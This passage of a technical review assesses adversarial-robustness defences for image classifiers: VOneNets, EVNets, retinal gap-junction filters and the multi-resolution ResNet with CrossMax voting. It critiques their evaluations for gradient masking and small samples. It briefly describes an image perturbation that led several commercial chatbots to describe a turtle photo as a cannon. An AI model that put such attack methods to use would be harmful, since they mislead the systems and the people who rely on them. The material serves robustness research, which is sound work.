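In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. They used it to replace the first of three convolutional layers in a small network, then attacked the network with 20 steps of PGD, averaging 10 gradients per step. They also ran AutoAttack with its option for averaging gradients. For comparison, they adversarially trained a similar three-layer network.

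Su and Kempe also tried a different front end, the wavelet scattering transform. It applies fixed wavelets, which are short wave patterns closely related to Gabor filters, at several sizes and orientations. It keeps the strength of each response, discards the exact position of the stripes, and applies a second set of wavelets to the result. It averages over small neighbourhoods only after both rounds, so the second wavelets can pick up detail that averaging would have removed. Su and Kempe added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation for every unit. The table gives their main results in per cent.

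| Front end | Noise | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | Neuron-like | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| VOneBlock | None | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Fixed random filters | Neuron-like | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Learned filters with adversarial training | None | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

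The VOneBlock's 9.5% accuracy under PGD is worse than always giving the same answer, which would score 10% under any attack because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. The adversarially trained network had almost the same clean accuracy as the VOneBlock and scored more than three times as high under PGD.

This experiment used much smaller pictures than the original, and its three-layer network may make poor use of 512 noisy channels. Its results are still enough to answer the question about budgets, and a later ImageNet test, described below, shows a similar collapse.

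The wavelet network did much better than the VOneBlock under PGD, although its filters were not tuned to monkey data. This result counts less against imitating biology than the paper's title implies, since wavelets that discard the position of their stripes behave somewhat like complex cells. The size of the output may matter more. The VOneBlock passed on 512 × 32 × 32 = 524,288 noisy values and the scattering transform 243 × 8 × 8 = 15,552. Later layers can average away much more noise when they have 34 times as many values to pool. Su and Kempe did not test this explanation.

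### Why AutoAttack gave a higher score

AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so a network should never appear more accurate against it than against plain PGD. In Su and Kempe's tests, every network without noise was less accurate against AutoAttack than against PGD, as expected, but every network with noise was more accurate.

The likely cause is that AutoAttack relies on a single run, which Liu and colleagues criticise. Suppose that a half-finished adversarial example fools a noisy network on three runs out of ten. AutoAttack checks the picture repeatedly as it goes, so one of these checks will probably succeed early on. It then saves the weak example as a success and stops working on that picture. With fresh noise, the network classifies the saved picture correctly seven times out of ten. Plain PGD instead keeps pushing the picture further for all 20 steps. This would explain the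 pattern if Su and Kempe scored the finished pictures in a fresh run, which is common practice, but they do not specify whether they did.

Whatever the exact cause, the 27.6% is not evidence of robustness. The lowest figure from any valid attack is the one to use, and for the VOneBlock that is 9.5%. AutoAttack can be misleading here, as with the random-filter network, which scored 11.3% under AutoAttack although PGD fooled it on nearly every picture. Of the best two designs, the wavelet network scores well above adversarial training under AutoAttack but about seven points below it under PGD. Even the PGD figures could fall under an attack with more steps, more gradient samples or a different loss.

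### EVNets: adding the retina and thalamus

The VOneBlock goes straight from pixels to V1. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) adds the stages in between. Its EVNets (Early Vision Networks) pass each image through a "SubcorticalBlock", which models the retina and LGN, then a VOneBlock, and finally an ordinary network.

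The SubcorticalBlock has two parallel pathways, named after two types of cell. The P pathway has three channels that compare colours, such as red against green, and the M pathway has a single channel without colour. Both begin by subtracting the picture's average brightness from every pixel and dividing by that average, so that a dim picture and a bright one produce similar signals. Next comes a filter with a centre and a surround that oppose each other:

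w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − k · exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²)

The first term is a narrow bump of radius r_c, and the second is a wider bump of radius r_s, scaled by the constant k. The two largely cancel where the image is uniform, but a small spot or an edge produces a strong response. The block then divides each response by a measure of the contrast around it, which prevents high-contrast areas from dominating, and finally adds noise. Piper and colleagues used an automatic search to find filter sizes and other constants that made the block's average behaviour match six properties measured in earlier experiments on LGN cells.

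Cells in the LGN are less noisy than cells in V1, so the SubcorticalBlock adds part of the noise and the VOneBlock adds enough to bring the variance up to the level of V1.

The attack was 64-step PGD on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, again averaging 10 gradients at each step. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each L∞ budget. Piper and colleagues trained their own slightly modified VOneResNet50 for the comparison.

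| Network | Unaltered | 1/1020 | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 23.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9 | 62.6 | 30.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| EVResNet50 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The new stages made no difference at the smallest budget and added eight points at 1/255. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, all three networks failed on at least 97% of the images. Averaged over twelve attacks with three norms, EVResNet50 scored 28.3% and an adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 31.3%. These averages hide how much the results depend on the budget, because EVResNet50 scored most of its points on very small perturbations.

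Piper and colleagues tested the attack more thoroughly than the VOneBlock's designers had. The attack stopped improving after about 32 steps, and averaging 64 gradients instead of 10 lowered accuracy only slightly, so noisy gradients probably do not explain much of the result. The checks used only 500 images and all relied on PGD with the cross-entropy loss, so they do not rule out a better attack of a different kind.

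The front end also made other networks more robust, but with a larger loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. It raised the average accuracy of the compact network EfficientNet-B0 under the weaker half of the attacks from 20.9% to 45.6%, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 68.1% to 61.4%. The small network CORnet-Z improved from 17.6% to 31.1% under attack and lost 8.5 points on unaltered pictures.

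Piper and colleagues then retrained EVResNet50 with one part removed at a time. Under the weaker attacks, the complete network averaged 53.8% robust accuracy. Removing the VOneBlock lowered this to 51.8%, slightly above the 50.5% of VOneResNet50. Four noisy channels that imitate the retina and LGN therefore protected the network about as well as 512 channels that imitate V1. Removing the contrast stage or the M pathway changed almost nothing, and removing the brightness stage raised robust accuracy slightly, to 55.1%. The P pathway mattered more, but without it the network also lost almost ten points of clean accuracy, probably because it could no longer distinguish colours.

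Removing the subcortical noise lowered accuracy by 5.3 points to 48.5%, below VOneResNet50. At 1/255 the drop was twice as large, from 38.8% to 28.2%. Piper and colleagues increased the noise in the VOneBlock to compensate, so they moved the noise to a later stage without reducing the total. All of the EVNet's advantage over the VOneNet under these attacks depended on adding some of the noise early. They did not report results for an EVNet without any noise, so the contribution of its filters alone is unknown.

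### The gap-junction filter

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modelled a different part of the retina. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. They let current flow from a cell with a higher voltage to one with a lower voltage, which smooths out differences between them. The "G-filter" simulates a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel:

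c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + Σⱼ g_gap(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Vᵢ is the voltage of cell i, c its capacitance, and Iᵢ the current that light produces in it. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value E_L, and the sum adds the current from each neighbour j. A larger g_gap means stronger connections and more smoothing. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds. Each cell's highest absolute voltage then becomes a pixel in the picture that an ordinary network classifies.

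Yue and colleagues tested the filter on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures with three networks. They attacked the networks with the single-step fast gradient sign method, using a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255), and with 30 steps of PGD, using a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). With the filter, a ResNet50 scored 56.9% under the single-step attack and 47.5% under PGD. When they also trained it on pictures with random black and white pixels, it scored 75.7% and 83.1%, respectively.

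In the last two results, a single-step attack did more damage than 30 steps of PGD with twice the budget, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. This happened because Yue and colleagues computed each perturbation on the network without the filter, then filtered the attacked picture and classified it, so the attacks did not account for the filter.

Yue and colleagues ran one adaptive attack. They rewrote the simulation as an equivalent network with 600 layers and fixed weights, so that gradients could pass through it, and used those gradients in both attacks. The attacks succeeded, and the gain in robustness disappeared. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

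One defence of the filter is that the brain sends no signals back to the retina, and that the visual system may use this to protect itself. The lack of feedback does not protect a computer model from a white-box attacker, who can calculate the gradient whether or not a real retina receives feedback. The high scores show only that the filter weakens perturbations designed for a network without it.

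### How much of the gain comes from the noise

Most of the measured robustness of VOneNets depends on noise, although noise needs suitable filters to work well. The best evidence comes from the original ablations. When Dapello and colleagues removed the noise from VOneResNet50 and retrained it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points to about 20.5%, only four points above an ordinary ResNet50. The next largest drop, 4.5 points, came from removing the complex cells. Drawing the filters' properties from uniform distributions instead of the ones measured in monkeys did not lower accuracy under attack.

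Dapello and colleagues also added the same neuron-like noise to an ordinary ResNet50, after its first block. This gave less than half of the VOneBlock's improvement on a score that combined attacks with ordinary damage such as blur. In the CIFAR-10 retest, noise with random filters scored 0.1% and V1 filters without noise scored 0.9%, but V1 filters with noise scored 9.5%. The filters and noise make each other more effective, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. In VOneResNet50, the filters alone supply roughly 4 of the 35 points, and the other 31 or so appear only when noise is present.

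Some of those 31 points could come from noise weakening the attack. To check this, Dapello and colleagues trained VOneResNet50 with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. Since no randomness was left to confuse the attacker, training with noise must have changed what the later layers learned. Adding noise to the training pictures seems to be a poor substitute. A ResNet50 trained on pictures with specially designed noise and altered textures scored 17.3% under the same attacks, barely more than the plain network.

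Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined a network's internal responses to find out how noise makes it more robust. Noise turns the network's response to one picture into a cloud of possible responses. They trained a linear classifier to tell the cloud for an unaltered picture from the responses to attacked versions of it. When the perturbations were small, the classifier often failed because the responses overlapped. The later layers have learned to give every point in the unaltered picture's cloud the same label, so a perturbation that keeps the response inside that cloud does little harm. A larger perturbation moves the response outside it, which fits the sharp drop in accuracy between perturbation sizes of 1/1020 and 4/255.

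More noise makes the clouds larger and hides larger perturbations, but eventually the clouds of different classes overlap too. In a CIFAR-10 version of the network, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack peaked at an intermediate level. Adversarial training instead keeps small changes to the picture small as they pass through the layers, whereas in a VOneNet they grow, as they do in an undefended network.

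The noise does not have to imitate neurons closely. In the 2021 experiments, replacing the neuron-like noise in VOneResNet50 with plain Gaussian noise of similar average strength made the network only marginally less robust. Su and Kempe had reached the opposite conclusion for the VOneBlock, because plain Gaussian noise left it with almost no accuracy under PGD. But their plain noise was also much weaker, which is probably enough to explain the result. With their settings, the neuron-like noise has a standard deviation of √0.07/0.35 ≈ 0.76 even in a unit that does not respond, and more in units that do. The strongest plain noise they tried had a standard deviation of 0.35 and lowered clean accuracy by just 1.4 points.

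Noise also improves robustness in speech recognition. The 2021 paper describes a speech network whose front end models the inner ear and has no V1 filters. With Gaussian noise added after the front end, the network was only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained version. It kept part of the gain in robustness from noise when the noise was added only during training.

The pattern of the noise may matter more than its resemblance to spikes. In the brain, noise is correlated between cells, so the activity of some cells tends to rise and fall together. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues attacked the pictures shown to a small network and recorded how the responses in one layer changed (*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, 2026). They then added random noise with the same correlations to that layer and retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures. On Fashion-MNIST,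 a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the network scored 54% under Auto-PGD with a budget of 0.10. It scored 37% when the correlations were removed from the noise and 26% when every unit received equal noise, although the total variance was the same in all three cases.

These networks did not necessarily need adversarial examples to shape the noise, because correlations that Preble and colleagues took from pictures with added Gaussian noise worked about as well. But the result is less certain than the size of the differences suggests. Against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, correlated noise had an advantage only for the largest perturbations, so part of its lead under Auto-PGD may come from gradients that are less useful to the attack. The tests also used small pictures of clothing, which are much easier to classify than ImageNet photographs.

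The biological filters probably help by removing fine detail and providing a suitable place to add noise, and wavelets can do both as well. An ImageNet experiment could test this by comparing V1 filters, wavelets and ordinary learned filters, with noise of the same strength in the same position. It would be informative mostly at perturbation budgets around 1/255, since at 4/255 even EVResNet50 has only three points of accuracy left to explain.

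## The multi-resolution ResNet: its design and its authors' tests

VOneNets and EVNets lose almost all their accuracy at the budgets that researchers normally use. The multi-resolution ResNet that Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) introduced in *Ensemble everything everywhere* borrows less from biology. It reads several noisy copies of a picture at once, takes a prediction from many of its layers, and combines the predictions with a voting rule named CrossMax. In August 2024 they reported that, without adversarial training, it matched or beat the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks at 8/255.

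### One picture, twelve channels

Take a CIFAR picture of a cat, with 32×32 pixels and three colour channels. The front end makes four copies, at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, and enlarges the small ones back to 32×32. Each value in the coarsest copy summarises a block of 8×8 original pixels, so the cat becomes sixteen blurry patches of colour. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, slightly simplified, copy i is

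xᵢ = up( down(x, dᵢ) + n₁ ) + n₂

Here "down" shrinks the picture to dᵢ × dᵢ pixels, "up" enlarges it again, and n₁ and n₂ are separate draws of Gaussian noise. The front end also shifts each copy by up to three pixels, changes its contrast a little, and moves its colours slightly towards or away from grey. It makes new random choices at test time too.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan give the standard deviation of the noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even the smaller figure is about three times the attacker's budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

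Four copies with three colour channels each make a stack of twelve channels. The front end enlarges every channel to 224×224, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, and passes the stack to a ResNet152 already trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The network's first layer accepts only three channels, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan replace it with one that accepts twelve. They also replace the last layer with one that returns a score for each CIFAR class. They give both new layers random starting weights, then fine-tune the whole network (continue its training) for a few passes through the CIFAR training pictures.

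Next they freeze the network and attach a linear classifier to each layer. Each classifier takes all of its layer's responses as one long list and turns them into a score for every class. For our cat, each layer now gives its own set of scores, and CrossMax combines these sets into a final answer. A network that combines predictions from its own layers is called a self-ensemble.

The coarse copies contain no information that the original picture lacks. Shrinking a picture is simple averaging, which an ordinary ResNet could learn to do, so the stack only makes coarse patterns easier to use. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that the stack also leaves the attacker fewer dimensions to work in. This is true of the 4×4 copy, which has 48 values, but the stack also includes the full-resolution copy, so an attacker can still use all 3,072 values if the network relies on fine detail.

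### Eye movements without a fovea

People never classify a single frozen image, because the eye makes tiny involuntary jumps, called microsaccades, even when a person stares at one point. Fort and Lakshminarayanan estimate that these jumps span roughly 2 to 100 minutes of arc. The centre of the eye can resolve about 1 minute of arc, so even the smallest jump moves the image by at least one "pixel" of the retina. Microsaccades are usually thought to keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision more robust, so the front end imitates them with random shifts.

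The four resolutions and the colour changes imitate saccades, the larger jumps of the gaze around a scene. These jumps give the brain versions of one object with different amounts of blur and colour before it identifies the object.

The network imitates the eye only loosely. Every copy in the stack covers the whole picture at one uniform resolution, and the network has no point of gaze, so it is not foveated in the strict sense. It also receives all the copies at once, whereas the eye collects its versions one after another. Fort and Lakshminarayanan acknowledge that computer vision has used stacks of progressively smaller copies, called Gaussian pyramids, since at least 1983. They drew on biology for the design but did not measure how closely the network's behaviour resembles the eye's.

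### What an attack does to each layer

A separate experiment motivated letting the layers vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached linear classifiers to the layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet152 and trained them on CIFAR-10. They then attacked the network's final output on 128 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack fooled the final layer, but the classifiers on early and middle layers lost little accuracy. If the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, most layers' classifiers would still classify it as a dog. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few layers.

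They also attacked five individual layers, from the first to the last, using 512 pictures for each. Accuracy fell to 0% at the layer under attack and stayed much higher at layers far from it. The network seemed to divide into early, middle and late groups of layers, and perturbations made for one group had little effect on the others. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper by Fort alone, reports that an attack on one layer has limited effect on the layers before and after it.

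The result for later layers is surprising, because they compute everything from the output of earlier ones. Each linear classifier sits on a side branch, which probably explains the result. The attacker changes the layer's responses in whatever way most affects that classifier's output, and the next layer of the main network may give those changes little weight.

Other researchers have seen part of the same pattern in networks based on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, an early report on these experiments, trained linear classifiers to detect simple concepts such as colour. Attacks altered the classifiers' output only in the later layers.

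The early layers still fail completely when someone attacks them directly, and in 2021 *LAFEAT* had already used the vulnerability of hidden layers to build stronger attacks on a range of defended networks. The experiments show that a perturbation made for one layer transfers poorly to another. Luo and colleagues similarly found that a perturbation made for a full image often failed on a crop of it. An attacker who knows that the layers vote will look for a perturbation that works on enough of them together.

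Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked self-ensembles built on an ordinary ResNet152 and on a vision transformer, without the multi-resolution input. With the last layer alone, or with an average over layers, accuracy fell to zero at an attack budget of around 3/255. With CrossMax, it was still above zero at 5/255. Disagreement between layers therefore added a little robustness against an attack on the whole vote, though not enough for the usual budget.

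### How CrossMax combines the layers

The simplest way to combine several predictors is to average their logits, but then an attacker can concentrate on one predictor and drive its score for the wrong class so high that it outweighs the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their alternative from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by exaggerating. CrossMax has three steps:

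1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers. In self-ensembles, where the layers differ in quality, take the k-th highest score instead. The released code uses k = 3.

Suppose three layers score a picture of a cat for the classes cat, dog and car, and an attacker has corrupted the third layer.

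| | Original scores (cat, dog, car) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Layer 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0, 10, 1 | −10, 0, −9 | −10, 0, −7 |

The original scores average 2.3 for cat, 4.7 for dog and 0.7 for car, so the prediction from averaging is dog. After CrossMax, the medians are 0, −1 and −2, so the prediction is cat.

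If the attacker now raises the third layer's dog score from 10 to 100, step 1 turns that layer's scores into −100 for cat, 0 for dog and −99 for car. Dog still gets 0 there, and the medians are still 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for car. To make dog win, the attacker has to corrupt a second layer. If layer 2's dog score rises from 2 to 4, the medians become −1 for cat, 0 for dog and −1 for car.

A plain median of the original scores would also have picked cat (3, against 2 for dog and 1 for car), so the example does not show what the two subtractions are for. Adding a constant to all of a layer's scores does not change the differences between them, and the first step removes any such constant by subtracting the maximum. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the second step less intuitive, and say that it stops a class from winning because of one outlying layer.

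The second subtraction also means that raising a layer's car score can lower car's combined score. Layer 2 gives car its best score after step 1. If that layer's original car score rises from 1 to 1.5, car's combined score falls from −2 to −2.5, because step 2 measures the other layers against the best one. If the car score rises by 0.5 in all three layers, the combined score stays at −2. An attacker steadily pushing the picture towards "car" sees no progress in car's combined score until car comes first in at least one layer. A gradient attack depends on such progress. CrossMax could therefore raise measured robust accuracy both by making the network harder to fool and by masking its gradients.

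The ablation of the two subtractions does not separate these effects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, combined them with variants of CrossMax, and ran the first two AutoAttack attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255. Robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the right order, 4% with the median alone or with only the first subtraction, and 0% with only the second or with both in reverse order. Nearly the whole gain appeared when they added the step that hides an attacker's progress, and they attacked every variant through its own combining rule.

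They ran a second ablation on a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble that had received some adversarial training. Taking the second-highest score for each class gave an accuracy of 46.9% without the subtractions and 57.8% with both. Keeping the subtractions but replacing the second-highest score with a mean reduced accuracy to 39.1%. They argue that CrossMax is probably not masking gradients, because accidental masking would have made the drop much larger. The argument is weak, because the variant with the mean still contains both subtractions and the random front end, either of which can obstruct an attack. A better test is to make adversarial examples on a copy of the network that averages its layers, then try them on the real one. When Zhang and colleagues did this, robust accuracy fell by about a third.

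### The reported results

Without adversarial training, the networks reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for networks with random components, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. At the time, the best networks on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan rank their CIFAR-10 network third by their own comparison, but this is not an official rank because RobustBench does not accept networks with random components.

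Their results tables have three columns of attack results, and the headline figures come from the most favourable one. The table below gives the main rows in per cent. "Re-run" is the column they call adversarial accuracy, which they describe as the accuracy when the attacked pictures are fed back into the network. The last two columns match AutoAttack's running count of pictures the network still classifies correctly after the first and second attacks.

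| Network | Unaltered | Re-run | Unbroken after attack 1 | Unbroken after attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Multi-resolution input only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 32.8 | 21.9 |
| Self-ensemble | 87.1 | 53.1 | 50.0 | 43.8 |
| Three checkpoints | 91.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 59.4 |
| Three self-ensembles | 90.2 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Three self-ensembles, adversarial training | 87.0 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
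| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Multi-resolution input only | 65.7 | 25.0 | 21.9 | 13.3 |
| Self-ensemble | 65.7 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 30.1 |
| Three checkpoints | 66.6 | 47.7 | 39.1 | 37.5 |
| Three self-ensembles | 67.7 | 48.2 | 40.6 | 37.3 |
| Three self-ensembles, adversarial training | 61.2 | 51.3 | 44.6 | 43.0 |

The re-run and the final count would agree for a network without randomness, but for this network they differ by up to 20 points, which affects whether it beats the leaders. On CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, the network scores 37.3% by the final count, five points below the leader, but is five points above the leader by the re-run. With adversarial training, switching from the re-run to the final count reduces the lead on CIFAR-100 from almost nine points to less than one and turns the lead on CIFAR-10 into a one-point deficit.

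Part of the gap arises because AutoAttack first classifies each picture once and attacks only those the network gets right. It returns an altered picture only if an attack succeeded, and otherwise returns the original. In the re-run, a random network will get right some of the pictures it first got wrong, although AutoAttack never attacked them. This probably matters more on CIFAR-100, where the network misclassifies about a third of unaltered pictures. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues attacked every picture, including those the network had first got wrong.

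The running count has the opposite fault, because AutoAttack scores each picture on a single run. Buntender (2024), in *Fixed evaluation of models with random defenses*, a proposed correction to AutoAttack's code, points out that this inflates the attack's success rate on the examples it finds but stops it from searching for stronger ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the most damaging one, the attack's success rate rose by up to 10 points on another kind of random defence. Neither column is a good estimate of what a determined attacker could do. Later adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of the publicly released version to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

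The number of test pictures is another problem. Most of the figures come from 128 pictures, because attacking a large random network is slow. The standard error of a 72% score on 128 pictures is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 128) ≈ 0.040

or four percentage points. The true re-run accuracy could easily be anywhere from 64% to 80%, a range too wide to support a place in the top three. The 4.4-point lead on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training is also only a little more than one standard error. The main CIFAR-100 results use 512 pictures, which brings the standard error down to about 2.2 points, so chance is a less likely explanation for those leads. The choice of column is the bigger problem there.

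### What each component contributes

On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input alone gave a re-run accuracy of 41%, compared with roughly 0% for an ordinary network at this budget. Adding the self-ensemble raised it to 53%, and combining three self-ensembles from separate training runs raised it to 72%. The corresponding accuracies on CIFAR-100 were 25%, 46% and 48%.

The headline CIFAR-10 result therefore comes from three ResNet152 networks, and a single one scores 19 points lower. The single-network figure is somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained self-ensembles with the released code and measured 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 with the same kind of AutoAttack test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the larger networks behind their best results, so others could not attack those directly.

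The oddest result in the table is for "three checkpoints", which are copies of the weights saved from the last three passes of a single training run. They should be nearly the same network and share most of their weaknesses. Yet combining them with CrossMax raised re-run accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 68%, more than the layers' votes did. Fort and Lakshminarayanan find this somewhat surprising. Running three checkpoints with separate noise may give steadier results than running one, and the checkpoints may differ more under attack than their similar weights suggest. Or CrossMax may make the attack less able to find examples that fool the network. An experimenter could check by testing CrossMax on examples that fool a plain average of the same three checkpoints.

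Any robustness the network has depends on its training as well as its design. Fort and Lakshminarayanan stress that fine-tuning needs a very small learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), with the best results near 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. At higher rates, the network reached good clean accuracy without becoming robust. Even at a suitable rate, robust accuracy peaked early in fine-tuning and then declined. Two networks with the same architecture, inputs and clean accuracy could therefore have very different robust accuracies. One explanation is that longer or faster fine-tuning overwrites useful features learned from ImageNet.

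Pretraining on ImageNet also complicates the claim that the method uses no extra data, since ImageNet contains over a million labelled photographs. To show that pretraining was not essential, Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a ResNet18 self-ensemble on CIFAR-10 from random weights. They also blended pairs of training pictures (mixup), which helped robustness only when combined with the multi-resolution input. On 1,024 pictures, the network had a clean accuracy of 76.9%, a re-run accuracy of 64.1%, and a final count of 44.5%, almost the same as the final count of 43.8% for the much larger pretrained self-ensemble. This is their best evidence that the design helps without pretraining, although the result differs by about 20 points depending on whether the re-run accuracy or the final count is used.

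For adversarial training, they made only a few passes, using only pictures altered with the single-step fast gradient sign method. This raised the CIFAR-10 self-ensemble's re-run accuracy from 53% to 68%. Mądry and colleagues had found that single-step training with a large perturbation budget left ordinary networks with no robustness to PGD, so either the multi-resolution input makes such brief training more effective, or this is another result that needs to be tested with a stronger attack.

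Jabary (2025) reproduced the network in a master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, and believed this to be the first independent reproduction. Jabary wrote a version from scratch, then switched to the official code when it appeared. That code contained improvements missing from the paper, such as randomly shuffling the order of the resolutions in the stack. Jabary tried all eight combinations of noise, shuffling and light adversarial training. Shuffling alone made the network less robust, and using all three together worked best. In the harder tests, the vote of the layers was consistently more accurate than the last layer alone, which supports the self-ensemble. But Jabary concludes that "zero-cost robustness" cannot be achieved without adversarial training. The main evaluation covered only CIFAR-10, because the network needed graphics processors with at least 80 gigabytes of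 memory and few were available.

### Attacks that look like pictures

Fort and Lakshminarayanan got recognisable pictures by attacking their multi-resolution ResNet, whereas attacking an ordinary classifier without a limit on the perturbation usually produces what looks like coloured static. Starting from CIFAR-100 pictures, they followed the gradient towards another class for 400 steps, allowing each pixel value to change by up to half its full range. A pear became two apples when the attack added an edge down the middle, a white cloud became the snow on a mountain, and an elephant became a dinosaur with green colouring and spikes. Starting from plain grey, the same procedure produced recognisable examples of many classes. In the same test, an adversarially trained network gave suggestive patterns and an ordinary ResNet152 gave noise.

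They propose an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a network will be robust if the attacks on it typically make sense to people. The intuition is that a network fooled only by real changes in what a picture shows has no hidden weaknesses to exploit. When they attacked their network to produce an image of an apple, an ordinary ResNet152 and an adversarially trained network also classified the image as an apple. The images made by attacking those two networks worked only on the network under attack.

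Other experiments in the same paper give a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made recognisable pictures from ordinary, undefended networks by changing how the attacker writes the perturbation:

P = Σᵣ up(Pᵣ)

Here each Pᵣ is a picture of r × r pixels, and the attacker adjusts all of them together, from 1×1 to 224×224. The largest alone could express any perturbation, but following the gradient spreads the changes over all the sizes, including the coarse ones that people notice. With random shifts and noise added, attacks on CLIP networks produced convincing images of Cambridge and sailing boats, and changed a portrait of Isaac Newton into one of Albert Einstein. Those networks had no defence, and an attacker can still fool them with static.

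Recognisable images can therefore come from the search procedure. The multi-resolution ResNet has coarse copies, shifts and noise built into it, so even a simple gradient attack passes through them and tends to find large, smooth changes. A better search could still find small, meaningless perturbations. Zhang and colleagues point out that robust networks often have interpretable gradients, but that interpretable gradients do not guarantee robustness. They cite an earlier defence, ME-Net, as another example of a network with interpretable perturbations and little robustness. They also found that only some of the successful small perturbations from their own attack on the multi-resolution ResNet were interpretable.

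The multi-resolution perturbation was useful for attacking other systems. Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a photograph of a sea turtle so that openly available CLIP networks matched it more closely to the words "a cannon", then showed it to four commercial chatbots. With changes of up to 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle. At 20/255 all four described a turtle. The attack needed no access to the chatbots' weights and took about a minute to compute on one graphics processor.

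### A small version of the alignment problem

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's aim goes beyond image classification, because they regard adversarial examples as a small, well-defined case of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. People can recognise a cat but cannot write down the rule they use, so they convey it to a network indirectly, through labelled pictures. The network learns a rule that agrees with theirs on almost every picture anyone tries, but an attacker can easily find pictures on which the two rules differ. Human values are just as hard to write down, and developers also convey them to AI systems indirectly. A system could agree with people in every ordinary test and still depart from their values in rare situations that a determined adversary can find.

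Fort thinks this makes adversarial training unsatisfying even where it works. It corrects mistakes one at a time, and there are too many possible pictures to correct every mistake. Fort compares this with chatbot guardrails, which developers patch against known misuse and users keep getting around. On this view, a network whose perception more closely resembled ours would need fewer patches. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe solving the problem for image classifiers as the first step towards aligning stronger AI systems.

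The analogy is strongest as an argument about testing, because average performance is a poor guide to the worst case in either setting. It gives less reason to think a solution would carry over. Everyone agrees that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so researchers know the right answer for every picture the attacker can make. But people often disagree about values, and an AI system can face choices with no agreed answer. A defence built from blurred copies of pictures also has no obvious counterpart for values.

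The argument about testing also applies to the multi-resolution ResNet. Fort and Lakshminarayanan distinguish between fixed tests and an active opponent who looks for the points where a network fails. AutoAttack searches for such points, but Croce and Hein fixed its methods four years before this network existed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also deliberately ran its version for random networks only at the end, without adjusting anything. That made the comparison with other networks fairer, but it also meant they had not tested the network against an opponent who knew about CrossMax.

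## How adaptive attacks have broken other architectural defences

Long before the multi-resolution ResNet appeared, researchers were breaking defences by studying how each one worked. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty published defences of all kinds that later analysis showed to be ineffective. By their count, Athalye and colleagues broke eight in one paper in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in another in 2020.

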